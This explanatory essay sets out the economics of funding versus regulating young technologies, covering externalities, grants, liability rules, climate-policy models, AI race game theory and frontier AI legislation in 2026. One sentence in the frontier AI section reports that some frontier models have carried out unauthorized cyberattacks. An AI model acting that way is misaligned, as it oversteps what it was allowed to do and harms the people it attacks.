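# Funding or Restricting a Young Technology, and Whether Frontier AI Needs Legislation Now

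## The choice governments face with a young technology

A government can pay for a new technology, restrict it, do both or leave it alone. It usually pays through grants, which are public money for research or development that the recipient does not repay. A US government grant paid for the graduate research of Google's founders, as Brundage and Bryson note in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Tax credits for research and free computing time also cover part of the cost with public resources, but without a direct payment. Regulation means binding rules on how people build, test, release or use a technology, ranging from a duty to disclose information to a ban. Speed limits are regulation, as are fire codes that require restaurants to install sprinklers.

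Officials have to decide whether to fund or restrict a technology while it is young, when they know least about what it will do. Leaving it alone is also a choice, because private funders then direct the research and whoever is harmed bears the damage.

Economists defend grants and regulation with the same basic idea. What a firm makes or discovers often affects people who neither sold nor bought anything, and the price does not reflect these effects, which economists call externalities. A spillover is a benefit of research that goes to people other than those who paid for it. For example, a farmer who gets his hay in a day before a storm gains from weather research that he never funded. An external harm is damage from a technology that falls on people other than its makers and buyers. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) uses the standard example of a homeowner who lives near a smokestack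 and breathes the smoke whether or not she has ever bought what the factory sells.

### Too little research, too much smoke

A firm decides whether to fund a research project by comparing the cost with what it expects to earn. If most of the benefit goes to others, it may reject research that is worthwhile for society. *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019) cites an estimate, based on three decades of American company data, that research returns about 60 percent to society and about 15 percent to the firm that does it. Suppose a project has those returns, but the firm's investors require 20 percent. The firm turns it down, and society goes without the 60 percent return. A grant covering half the cost would halve the firm's outlay without changing its earnings, so its return would double to 30 percent and the project would go ahead.

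Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives the classic explanation of why the firm keeps so little of an invention's value. It treats invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Any buyer can also copy it at little or no cost and undercut the seller. A discovery can serve a million users as easily as one, so the ideal price for using it is close to zero, but at that price nobody would earn anything by discovering it. Research is also risky, and no insurer will cover a failed invention because the cover would weaken the inventor's will to succeed. For these reasons, private firms will invest less in invention than they should.

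Patents solve only part of the problem. Arrow imagines a researcher who finds, after long testing, that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might make users of the metal pay. But if the finding also leads a second inventor to test chemically related metals, that inventor should in fairness pay too, as should everyone who benefits from his results, and no patent office could trace all those payments. The problem is worst for basic research, which is used only as an input to other research. Arrow concluded that government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, has to finance it. He was much less sure how much it should spend, and could suggest only looking at past rates of return and adjusting.

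The returns are hard to measure. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming have kept about 2.2 percent of the total gain from their innovations since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), the National Bureau of Economic Research's digest of his paper. An early study by Zvi Griliches put the return on hybrid corn research at 700 percent a year as of 1955, with nearly all of it going to consumers through lower prices and bigger harvests. Griliches warned that this was like calculating the profitability of oil drilling from one successful well and leaving out the dry holes. Innovation Growth Lab's evidence review, *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), estimates that every £1 spent on research produces £5 to £20 in social value, a range too wide to justify relying on a single number. The evidence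 that social returns exceed private ones is much firmer, and Bloom and colleagues find that the literature consistently shows a large gap between them.

In some markets, though, firms may do too much research, and a government that pays for more of it then makes things worse. A drug company, for example, can spend billions on a medicine that is barely better than a rival's and still take most of the rival's customers. Its shareholders do very well, but patients gain almost nothing.

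External harm has the opposite effect. Suppose one more tonne of steel earns a mill $10 and does $15 of damage to the people who live nearby. The mill makes the steel because it doesn't pay for the damage, and society as a whole ends up $5 poorer. The mill therefore produces too much steel and too much smoke. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm. If the tax were $15 a tonne, the mill would stop making steel that earns it $10 a tonne but keep making steel that earns it $20. By the same logic, Pigou wanted activities that benefit others to receive a subsidy equal to the benefit.

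Ronald Coase objected in 1960 that the parties can sometimes settle the matter themselves. In Helbling's version, a landlord pays a factory to pollute less. If the payment is more than the profit the factory gives up but less than the extra rent the landlord can charge for cleaner air, both gain and no official has to get involved. But the bargain requires clear property rights, low negotiating costs and two parties who know the same facts. A landlord and a factory might meet these conditions, but the whole population of the earth cannot negotiate with everyone who burns coal, so greenhouse gases are the stock example of a harm that private bargaining will not fix.

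### Before the harm or after it

People often confuse two similar-sounding distinctions about timing. The first is between proactive and reactive legislation. A legislature acts proactively if it passes a statute before the harm it wants to prevent has occurred on a large scale, and reactively if it waits until the harm has occurred.

Governments also choose whether a rule applies before or after harm occurs, which is a separate question from when they pass the statute. Ex ante rules, such as tests, licences and safety standards, apply before any harm. Ex post rules apply after it and consist mostly of liability and fines. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gives examples. When someone cuts down a tree in their garden, the fear of a lawsuit makes them careful enough, and requiring a permit would waste time. With air pollution, writing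 good rules is cheaper than having everyone affected sue every polluter. The United States uses both approaches for medicines. A manufacturer must test a drug before the Food and Drug Administration licenses it, and remains liable if the drug later injures people.

A fire code that a city adopts after a deadly fire is reactive legislation with an ex ante rule. A statute that makes owners of delivery drones pay for injuries, passed before any drone has hurt anyone in the country, is proactive legislation with an ex post rule.

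Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, gives a numerical example. Sprinklers cost a restaurant $2,000 and cut the risk of a fire from 4 percent to 1 percent. A fire does $100,000 of harm, so sprinklers reduce the expected harm from $4,000 to $1,000 and are worth having. Under an ex ante rule, an inspector checks every restaurant, at $500 a visit. Under a negligence rule, which makes the owner pay for a fire only if he took too little care, a court investigates only after a fire. With sprinklers in place, that happens 1 percent of the time, so enforcement costs an average of $5 per restaurant. The owner still installs them, because going without would mean $4,000 in expected damages.

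That is a hundredfold saving for the ex post rule, but it depends on the owner being able to pay for the harm. If he has only $30,000, his expected loss without sprinklers is 4 percent of that, or $1,200, so he won't spend $2,000 on them. Shavell accepts this point and recommends using both kinds of rule. His earlier article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), lists four factors that should determine the mix: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

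When a technology is new and no accidents have yet reached a court, a firm cannot tell how much care a judge will later say it should have taken. Kolstad and colleagues, whose example in 1987 was genetic engineering, show that this uncertainty can lead the firm to take too little care or too much. A safety standard that the firm knows in advance can correct the error. They also find that the efficient standard is lower when firms face liability as well than when the regulator relies on the standard alone.

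### Early policy that does not restrict

People who say that it is too early to make policy for a technology usually have restrictions in mind. In 2015, when AI meant search engines, game-playing programs and driverless-car trials, the economist Andrew McAfee wrote that it was "way too early" for explicit AI policy, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the BBC that it was much too early to think about regulation. Brundage and Bryson replied the following year that AI already affected billions of people, and that policy can speed a field up or change its direction as well as slow it down. The United States already had plenty of AI policy, though little of it was labeled as such. A competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had advanced driverless cars and helped to attract large corporate investment. Research tax credits, patent law and liability law also shaped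 the field. Brundage and Bryson mostly recommended more policies that support AI: AI experts in government, more money for civilian research and for work on safety and ethics, an advisory service for small businesses and charities, and ongoing forecasting.

This is a good answer to McAfee, who had lumped policy and regulation together, but a weaker one to Hassabis, who spoke only of regulation. Grants and expertise could be useful early even if binding rules are not.

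Binding rules need not hold a technology back. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, start from the fact that courts make mistakes. A firm that cannot predict whether a court will blame it for an accident faces a risk it can do little about, and may stay out of the business. If a regulator sets a safety standard in advance, and compliance reduces or removes the firm's liability, some firms will enter that would otherwise have stayed out. This theoretical result holds only under certain conditions, including that the activity is worth more to society than to the firm, as it is when its benefits spill over to others.

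### The common rule of thumb

Most people think that grants speed a technology up and regulation slows it down. This suggests a simple rule: fund a technology if its benefits exceed its dangers, and restrict it if they don't. The rule seems obviously right in easy cases, such as funding a promising vaccine or banning a toy with lead paint on it. Later sections test it on harder cases.

### Frontier AI

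Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Training such a model usually starts with having it predict the next word or fragment of a word in an enormous body of text and computer code. This produces a foundation model, which people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. It costs a great deal to make. One bill in Congress would cover only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines the term more narrowly, as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition used here leaves open how dangerous the models are. The large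 benefits and the large dangers both come from the models being good at so many things. A model that can find the flaws in a company's software helps the company to repair them, and also helps a thief to break in. Which of them gains more depends partly on whether defenders patch faster than attackers strike. Knowledge of chemistry and biology is likewise useful for both medicines and weapons. Patients and pupils can benefit without having paid for the research, and the harm can reach people who have never used a model.

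In December 2026 the question is urgent in Washington. Frontier models now solve long, complex problems on their own, and some have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 percent of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast". That same month, the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills before Congress, which has no consensus on what a law should contain. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override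 a veto, and Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, identifies openings for legislation where the parties agree but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

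## Why benefits and dangers should not be added into one sum

To apply the rule of thumb, a government adds up everything good and bad about a technology and checks whether the total is positive or negative. But a technology consists of many projects, which different firms undertake for different reasons. A policy helps only if it changes which of these projects go ahead, or how.

For any one project:

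social value = private profit + spillover − expected external harm

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Society gains if a technology's benefits exceed its expected harm, but the firm developing it considers only its own profit.

Suppose a technology consists of just two projects. Project A would lose its firm $2 million, but other people would gain $6 million from its discoveries and it would harm nobody, so its social value is $4 million. Project B would earn its firm $10 million and also bring other people $6 million in benefits, but its expected harm is $20 million, so its social value is −$4 million. The technology's total social value is therefore zero.

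| Policy | A's firm gets | B's firm gets | What goes ahead | Social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 10 | B | −4 |
| Grant of 3 to every project | 1 | 13 | A and B | 0 |
| Tax of 11 on every project | −13 | −1 | Neither | 0 |
| Pay for spillovers, charge for harm | 4 | −4 | A | 4 |

Grants and taxes do not change the last column directly, because what the treasury loses the firm gains, and the reverse.

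With no policy, the wrong project goes ahead: B proceeds and A does not. The uniform grant gets A started, but it also gives 3 to B's firm, which would have gone ahead anyway. The uniform tax stops B but makes A even less attractive. Only the last policy results in A going ahead without B.

The rule of thumb also fails when the total is not zero. If B's harm is 19, the technology comes to +1, and a government that follows the rule funds it, gets both projects and gains 1. If the harm is 21, the technology comes to −1, and the government restricts it, gets neither project and gains nothing. In both cases the best policy would have been to get A without B, for a gain of 4.

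The rule worked for the vaccine and the lead-painted toy because each was a single product with one effect that outweighed everything else. It would also work if a government had to choose between all of a technology and none of it, but governments rarely face that choice.

### One tool for each failure

Neither half of the successful policy works alone. If the government pays for spillovers but doesn't charge for harm, both firms collect 6 and both projects go ahead, for a total of 0. If it charges for harm but doesn't pay for spillovers, B stops but A still loses money, so the total is again 0.

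The principle that a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has targets goes back to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. It works the same way as needing two equations to solve for two unknowns. For market failures, this means one instrument per failure. Grist, an environmental news site, calls it a fundamental principle of economics that two market failures need two instruments.

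Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004), in *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, apply it to clean technology. The inventor of a cleaner power plant is held back by both external harm and spillovers, because customers won't pay extra to spare other people the smoke, and rivals will copy the design. An emissions tax gives customers a reason to buy the plant, but the inventor still keeps only part of the return. A research grant makes the plant cheaper to invent but gives nobody a reason to buy it. Jaffe and colleagues therefore want both policies, and expect the one aimed at emissions to matter more.

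The charge should also depend on the harm itself. Suppose B's firm could install a safeguard that costs 4 and cuts the expected harm from 20 to 5. The project would then have a profit of 6, a spillover of 6 and a harm of 5, so it would be worth 7 to society. A firm that receives the spillover and pays for the harm gets 7 with the safeguard and −4 without it, so it installs the safeguard.

Now suppose the government subtracts B's spillover of 6 from its harm of 20 and imposes a flat tax of 14. The firm gets −4 without the safeguard and −8 with it, so it abandons a project that could have been worth 7. Even for one project, taxing the net figure can be a mistake, because the firm then gains nothing by making the project safer.

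### What two climate models found

Climate economists have estimated how much it costs to use the wrong policy tool. In *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation*, Fischer and Newell (2008) model American electricity in two stages. During the first five years, renewable energy producers can lower their future costs through research and practice. During the next twenty, they generate power at the lower cost. Fischer and Newell assume that innovators keep half of what their research is worth, in line with studies that estimate its return to society at about twice the return to the innovator.

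They then test six policies one at a time, setting each at the level that cuts carbon dioxide emissions by 4.8 percent, the same cut a price of $7 a ton would achieve. Since the cut is always the same, they can compare the policies by cost without saying what a stable climate is worth.

| Policy | Cost compared with an emissions price |
|---|---|
| Price on emissions | 1.00 |
| Limit on average emissions per unit of power, with tradable permits | 1.41 |
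| Tax on all fossil-fuel power | 1.61 |
| Minimum share for renewables | 2.04 |
| Subsidy for renewable power | 2.47 |
| Subsidy for renewable research | 12.49 |

The emissions price is cheapest because it cuts emissions in several ways at once. Generators switch from coal to gas, customers use less power, and renewable producers expand and do more research. The tax on fossil-fuel power costs more because it treats coal and gas alike, although coal emits more than twice as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity. The flat tax on project B has the same flaw.

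The research subsidy does worst because it barely reduces emissions until renewables become cheaper. Emissions fall by only 0.4 percent in the first stage, so nearly all of the cut has to come in the second. To achieve that, the government would have to pay 88 percent of the cost of renewable research, and research would have to rise to about forty times its usual level.

Fischer and Newell achieve the same 4.8 percent cut by combining a 50 percent research subsidy, a small subsidy for early renewable power and an emissions price of $4.50 a ton. Achieving that cut with an emissions price alone cost $240 million a year, but the combination produces a surplus of $40 million, before counting any benefit to the climate. The surplus comes mainly from the research subsidy, and the emissions cut comes mainly from the price. By itself, the research subsidy would produce a surplus of $200 million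 a year because it corrects underinvestment in research, but it would cut emissions by only 1.4 percent.

The exact penalty for relying on research subsidies is uncertain. It falls from 12.49 to about 3.5 if innovators keep only a quarter of the value of their research, and rises to about 44 if research is less productive. But the research subsidy is the most expensive single policy in every version Fischer and Newell try. They caution that they studied gradual improvements to existing technology, and that research policy may matter more where deep cuts depend on a breakthrough.

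*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy over the long run. The economy makes its goods from a clean input and a dirty one, which stand for non-fossil and fossil energy. In each period of the model, scientists choose which of the two to work on, and each success builds on earlier successes in the same field. Dirty technology starts ahead and has the larger market, so work on it pays better. Scientists therefore choose it, which puts it further ahead. If the government does nothing, this continues until the environment collapses.

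A carbon tax can break the cycle by making dirty production so unprofitable that scientists leave the field. But the tax is then used both to cut emissions and to redirect research, and a tax high enough to redirect research may be much higher than today's emissions justify. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the best policy combines a carbon tax to cut emissions, a subsidy for clean research to redirect scientists, and a subsidy for the use of machines to offset the monopoly prices their makers charge.

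Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the result with world energy data from 2002 to 2006, and define disaster as 6°C of warming. In one version, where clean and dirty energy are close substitutes and the discount rate is 1.5 percent a year, the carbon tax has to start 40 times higher without the research subsidy. Across four versions, they find that relying on the carbon tax alone costs as much as a permanent loss of between 1.02 and 3.15 percent of consumption. When clean and dirty energy are close enough substitutes, both the tax and the research subsidy can be temporary. Once clean technology is far enough ahead, scientists choose it without help.

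These percentages are only illustrations, because Acemoglu and colleagues assumed two values for how easily clean energy replaces dirty energy rather than estimating it. However, Aghion et al., in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, found empirical evidence for the mechanism in car-industry patents from 80 countries. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including taxes, patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less combustion-engine technology. Firms also tended to keep working on the technologies they had worked on before.

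In both models a combination of tools works better than any single one, but the models differ on which tool should contribute most. In Fischer and Newell's model, most of the emissions cuts come from the price on emissions. In most versions of the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the research subsidy allows the carbon tax to stay small. One likely reason is that the models cover different time spans. Over 25 years renewables become somewhat cheaper, while over a century or more they can replace fossil fuels. The principle of one tool per failure implies that a government should use both, but it doesn't determine how much of each.

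### Rewarding careful developers or punishing careless ones

So far each firm has made its decision alone, but in a race its decision also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies this with a model from *evolutionary game theory*, in which players copy whichever strategy has been most successful. It builds on the AI race model in *To regulate or not* (2019).

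Two developers race over many rounds. In every round, each either takes safety precautions, which require money and time, or skips them. They split market income in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A developer who skips precautions may have a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

Suppose that a careless developer is *s* times as fast as a careful one, that the probability of disaster is *p*, and that the prize is so large that little else matters. Two careless developers finish *s* times as fast as two careful ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. As a pair, they do better than two careful developers if *s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1. But a careless developer who races a careful one wins the whole prize, which gives each developer a further reason to be careless. A developer who is equally likely to meet either kind of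 rival does better by being careless if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1.

If carelessness doubles a developer's speed, this gives three ranges:

- If the risk of disaster is below 50 percent, the developers are better off if both skip precautions, and they do.
- If it is between 50 and 83 percent, they would be better off if both were careful, but the race pushes them to be careless.
- If it is above 83 percent, they are careful without any encouragement.

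Han and colleagues see a need for regulation only in the middle range. In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, but this strategy doesn't help here.

The model then lets careful developers respond to their rivals. A careful developer can punish a careless one by slowing it down, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, or reward another careful developer by sharing knowledge or staff. Either response also slows the developer that makes it. If the prize is large and the punishment is harsh enough to bring both developers to a halt, careful development prevails throughout the middle range.

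When the risk is low, the group gains from speed, and punishment does damage by taking that gain away. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. The effect resembles that of the uniform tax of 11, which would fall on useful and harmful projects alike. In several of the cases they study, rewards avoid this problem and lead to safe choices and faster development. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) explores another remedy, punishing only developers who break a safety promise they chose to make. According to Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, this greatly reduces unsafe behavior in the middle range of risk without holding back useful innovation when the risk is low.

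This model does not show that governments should reward AI companies and avoid punishing them. In the model, the careless developer loses its winnings in a disaster and no one outside the race is harmed, so a 49 percent chance of disaster can be acceptable in exchange for double the speed. If the disaster also hurt the public, the range in which sanctions do damage would shrink and might vanish. The rewards and punishments also come from rival developers, who slow themselves down by using them, while a government that issues fines or grants has different costs and powers.

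The models do support the narrower point that a sanction can stop worthwhile work if it doesn't depend on how risky the work is. A reward for care doesn't have that drawback, but a developer who earns more by cutting corners can turn it down.

### Unknown harms, shared discoveries and limited money

The two-project example assumed that the government knew B's expected harm to be 20. Nobody has such a figure for a harm that has never happened, and a catastrophe may be both unlikely and too large to price. But the charge does not have to equal the expected harm. After the payment for its spillover, B's firm would make 16, so any charge above 16 stops the project, as does a ban. The government does need to know that B is dangerous and A is not. If it can't tell them apart, it can use only the uniform grant and the uniform tax.

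This is a much bigger problem for some technologies than for others. A power company can measure its carbon dioxide emissions in tons, but there is no such unit for the danger of a new AI model or an engineered microbe.

Catastrophes also weaken the case for charges. A firm that could never pay for the damage, like Shavell's restaurant owner with only $30,000, has little reason to worry about being charged for it, so a safety rule may work where a charge would not. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, environmental collapse is infinitely bad, and the best policy has to keep dirty production below a fixed ceiling whatever the economic cost. Jaffe and colleagues doubt that firms would develop the technology needed to deal with catastrophic climate change even if the emissions price correctly reflected the expected damage, which is a reason for more public research in addition to the limits.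 So when harm has no price, governments should rely less on taxes and more on rules, but they still need separate tools. Adding benefits and dangers into a single total wouldn't help, because that also requires a price for the harm.

The problem is harder when one discovery serves both good and bad projects. In the example, A and B were separate, and Acemoglu and colleagues likewise assume that clean research improves only clean machines. Suppose instead that A's published result helps criminals to do expected harm of 5. If the police can stop them, the government should still fund A and enforce the law against the misuse. If nobody can stop them, A is worth −1 instead of 4, and the government shouldn't fund it in that form. The benefits and dangers of project A do then belong in one sum, but that sum should include only the harm that no other rule can prevent. This limits the principle,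 especially for knowledge that anyone can copy and use in secret.

The last objection is that governments have limited money and attention, so in practice the tools compete. Money is the smaller problem. Taxes discourage some useful activity, but if each dollar raised costs the economy an extra 30 cents, paying A's firm 6 lowers the project's value from 4 to 2.2, so it is still worth funding. A charge on harm can also help pay for grants. In Fischer and Newell's model, the $7 emissions price raises $16.4 billion a year, while even the enormous research subsidy costs the government only $5.5 billion. A shortage of scientists may be harder to fix. Jaffe and colleagues note that when a government suddenly spends more on research, some of the money goes into higher salaries for scientists already in the field.

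Politics is a more serious obstacle. The same emissions price costs electricity customers $15.5 billion a year unless the government returns the revenue, while the research subsidy saves them $5 billion, so politicians would probably rather announce the subsidy. Jaffe and colleagues add that subsidies bring large benefits to a few recipients and spread the cost thinly over everyone else. The US government had largely put off limiting greenhouse gases, but its 2004 budget request proposed about $1.3 billion for climate-related research and a similar amount to help new technology spread.

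If only one tool can pass, it may or may not be better than nothing. In the two-project example, either tool alone raises the total from −4 to 0. But a third project might have a profit of −2, a spillover of 6 and a harm of 20. No firm would undertake it without help. If the government pays for spillovers and doesn't charge for harm, the project goes ahead and society loses 16. A charge without a grant can also make things worse. A project with a profit of 1, a spillover of 6 and a harm of 3 is worth 4 to society, but a charge of 3 would stop it.

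Jaffe and colleagues therefore accept research subsidies as a substitute for an emissions policy only if the subsidies' own benefits exceed their costs. Fischer and Newell warn that a research subsidy alone is not the next best policy for governments that cannot pass even a modest emissions price. In their model, a minimum share for renewables cuts emissions by the same amount at about a sixth of the cost.

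## What grants achieve, and what they can change in frontier AI

In the two-project example, the government knew that a grant would start project A and that project B's firm would go ahead with or without one. Real officials can't be sure which applications resemble A. To judge whether grants work, economists have to estimate how much extra research the money causes and what that research is worth.

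### The average dollar and the next one

Studies of single inventions, like the one Griliches made of hybrid corn, leave out the failures. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid it by looking at the whole American economy. Imagine that the country stopped all research for one year and then resumed exactly the same projects. It would save a year's research spending, or about 2.7 percent of GDP. But every later improvement would arrive a year late. Income per person normally grows by about 1.8 percent a year, so people would be 1.8 percent poorer in every future year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that permanent loss is worth 36 percent of one year's income today. So:

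benefit per dollar of research = (0.018 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027 = $13.30

The total for research spending includes every failed project, and GDP already nets out the customers whom one firm takes from another.

The figure is too high if growth also needs things other than research, or if research pays off slowly. With a 20-year delay, the benefit falls to $4.90. It falls to $4 if new ideas are useless until someone builds them into new machines and buildings, and the cost of those is counted too. Other corrections raise the figure. GDP misses most of the value of longer lives, for instance, and including health and similar gains can bring the figure above $20. Jones and Summers find it hard to bring the estimate below $4.

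This is an average over all research, but a government setting next year's budget needs to know what the next dollar will return. In the simplest growth models, the next dollar returns as much as the average one, because twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In other models, researchers increasingly duplicate each other's work. In the most pessimistic version Jones and Summers try, doubling research produces only 17 percent more innovation, and the next dollar earns 28 percent as much as the average one. If the average is $4, the next dollar would then return about $1.12.

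Jones and Summers do not combine their two most pessimistic assumptions in this way. They expect the return on extra research to be high, partly because nobody is good at predicting which projects will succeed. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for start-ups barely predicted which ones would make money. If public funders are equally bad at it, the projects they turn down may be nearly as good as the ones they accept.

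The average also combines public and private research, so it cannot show whether government-funded research does better or worse than the rest, as Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*.

### Evidence from budget changes and cut-offs

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied only government funding. They examined every significant change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five federal agencies: the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They used the history behind each change and statistical controls to isolate shifts that were largely unexpected and plausibly unrelated to other influences on productivity. They then tracked American business productivity from 1948 to 2021.

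When a shift in nondefense budgets raised the government's stock of research by 1 percent, productivity eventually rose by about 0.2 percent, though this became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Part of the gain came from schools, roads and power systems that state and local governments built in the meantime. After removing that part, Fieldhouse and Mertens put the return on nondefense research at 140 to 210 percent, meaning that an extra dollar's worth of research raises output by $1.40 to $2.10 a year until the knowledge goes out of date. Private research spending also rose slightly, so public money had not simply replaced it.

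They found no clear effect from defense research within 15 years. Secrecy may limit its spillovers, and more of the money goes to developing products than to basic science. The benefits might also take longer to appear.

These estimates are closer to what a budget official needs, because they come from changes in spending. But they describe the changes Congress made, and most of the extra nondefense money went to NASA, with NIH next. Spending on a computing cluster may not earn the same return as spending on the moon landing and medical research.

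*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) traces medical research more directly. NIH reviewers score grant applications, and each institute funds them in order of rank until its money runs out. Near that cutoff, who gets funded is a matter of luck. If an unusually large share of the borderline applications in one research area falls above the cutoff, the area receives a windfall that has little to do with its promise. Azoulay and colleagues compared areas that did and didn't receive windfalls, and linked grants to scientific articles and those articles to the patents that cite them.

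An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology firms, or about one patent for every two to three grants. The count includes all private patents in the affected area, even those unrelated to NIH funding, so cuts to firms' own research would have lowered it. Half of the new patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. Arrow thought no patent office could trace this kind of spillover. The patents' value is hard to estimate because a few patents are extremely valuable and most are not.

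### When a grant pays for what would have happened anyway

Additionality is the share of funded work that would not have happened without the grant. When public money replaces money that a firm would have spent itself, it crowds out private investment. Suppose additional research produces $5 of benefits for every dollar spent on it, but only a fifth of the funded work is additional. Each public dollar then buys $1 of benefits. The other 80 cents goes to the firm's shareholders, though the government could have used it to start something else.

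The best evidence on additionality among firms comes from the Small Business Innovation Research program, through which federal agencies give grants to small companies. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, studied more than 4,500 firms that applied to the Energy Department between 1995 and 2013. A typical competition had 11 applicants and one or two winners. Officials ranked the applicants without knowing how many awards there would be, so the lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser were similar, and Howell could attribute later differences between them to the grant.

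A first-stage grant of up to $150,000 increased a firm's later patents, weighted by citations, by about 250 percent, its employment by 19 percent and its revenue by 15 percent. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), found that a grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. *The causal effects of R&D grants* used the same method on a European program modeled on the American one and also found sizable effects.

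The second-stage grant, worth up to $1 million, did much less. It doubled citation-weighted patents but had no detectable effect on employment, revenue or wages. Howell could not compare near-winners with near-losers at this stage, and her simpler comparison probably overstates the grant's effect, which makes the weak result more convincing. Almost 40 percent of first-stage winners never applied for the second grant, according to her NBER research overview, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Many had venture capital by then. The program also barred firms that had changed their business strategy or were more than half owned by investors, so some of the most promising ones did not apply.

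The effect of a new award on a firm's patents also fell by 20 percent with each award the firm had already won from the program. Howell concludes that grants crowd out private investment at the larger firms that win many of them, and do the most good at young, small firms that are short of money.

Tax relief can fail in the same way. More than 14 countries and most American states give tax credits to angel investors, who put their own money into start-ups. Howell and her co-authors found that the state credits raised the number of angel investments by about 18 percent but did not seem to create high-tech firms or jobs. Relatives and company insiders often claimed the credit for investments they would have made anyway. Investors looking for the next giant company hardly cared about the credit, because it is trivial compared with the return from such a company.

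### Who still needs public money in AI

The companies that build frontier AI have far more money than Howell's cash-starved start-ups. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026), and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Some of this pays for ordinary cloud computing, and a data center is not research, but the total shows how much these companies can spend when they want to build something.

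In July 2026, the US government pledged $5 billion. Even if agencies spent all of it within a year, it would equal about 0.7 percent of the four companies' plans, but the money has a different purpose. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that it will pay for research awards, scientific datasets and research facilities that use AI for science. The pledge makes the Genesis Mission somewhat more concrete. President Trump launched that effort in November 2025 to bring AI into government laboratories, without a set budget. According to Mother Jones, Trump announced in October 2026 that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Amazon had committed more than $2.4 billion to the mission.

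Smaller sums go to computing for people outside the companies. In August 2026, NSF announced a $100 million program of state and regional hubs to give researchers, students and teachers access to computing power and data. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot program since 2024, offers similar access on a national scale, and in June a House committee voted 29 to 0 to write it into law. Britain put £225 million into Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for researchers that opened in Bristol in 2025.

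Some of the larger foreign programs are investments, which makes them hard to compare with grants. The European Commission's InvestAI plan of February 2025 aimed to raise €200 billion, mostly from private investors, with €20 billion of the total for very large computing centers. A Chinese state-backed AI fund set up in January 2025 had about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, to invest in companies.

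The claim that grants for building more capable general-purpose models now add little is convincing for the leading companies' own models. The $725 billion alone does not establish this, because if AI research has large spillovers, companies may still do less of it than would be best for society, however much they spend. But Howell's results suggest that a grant to a rich firm mostly pays for work it already planned. A subsidy big enough to change those plans would cost far more than any of the American sums above and, like the uniform grant to A and B, would speed up the dangerous projects along with the useful ones.

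It is much less convincing for universities. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsored the research resource bill, argued that as advanced AI requires more computing, the research might happen only behind closed doors at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

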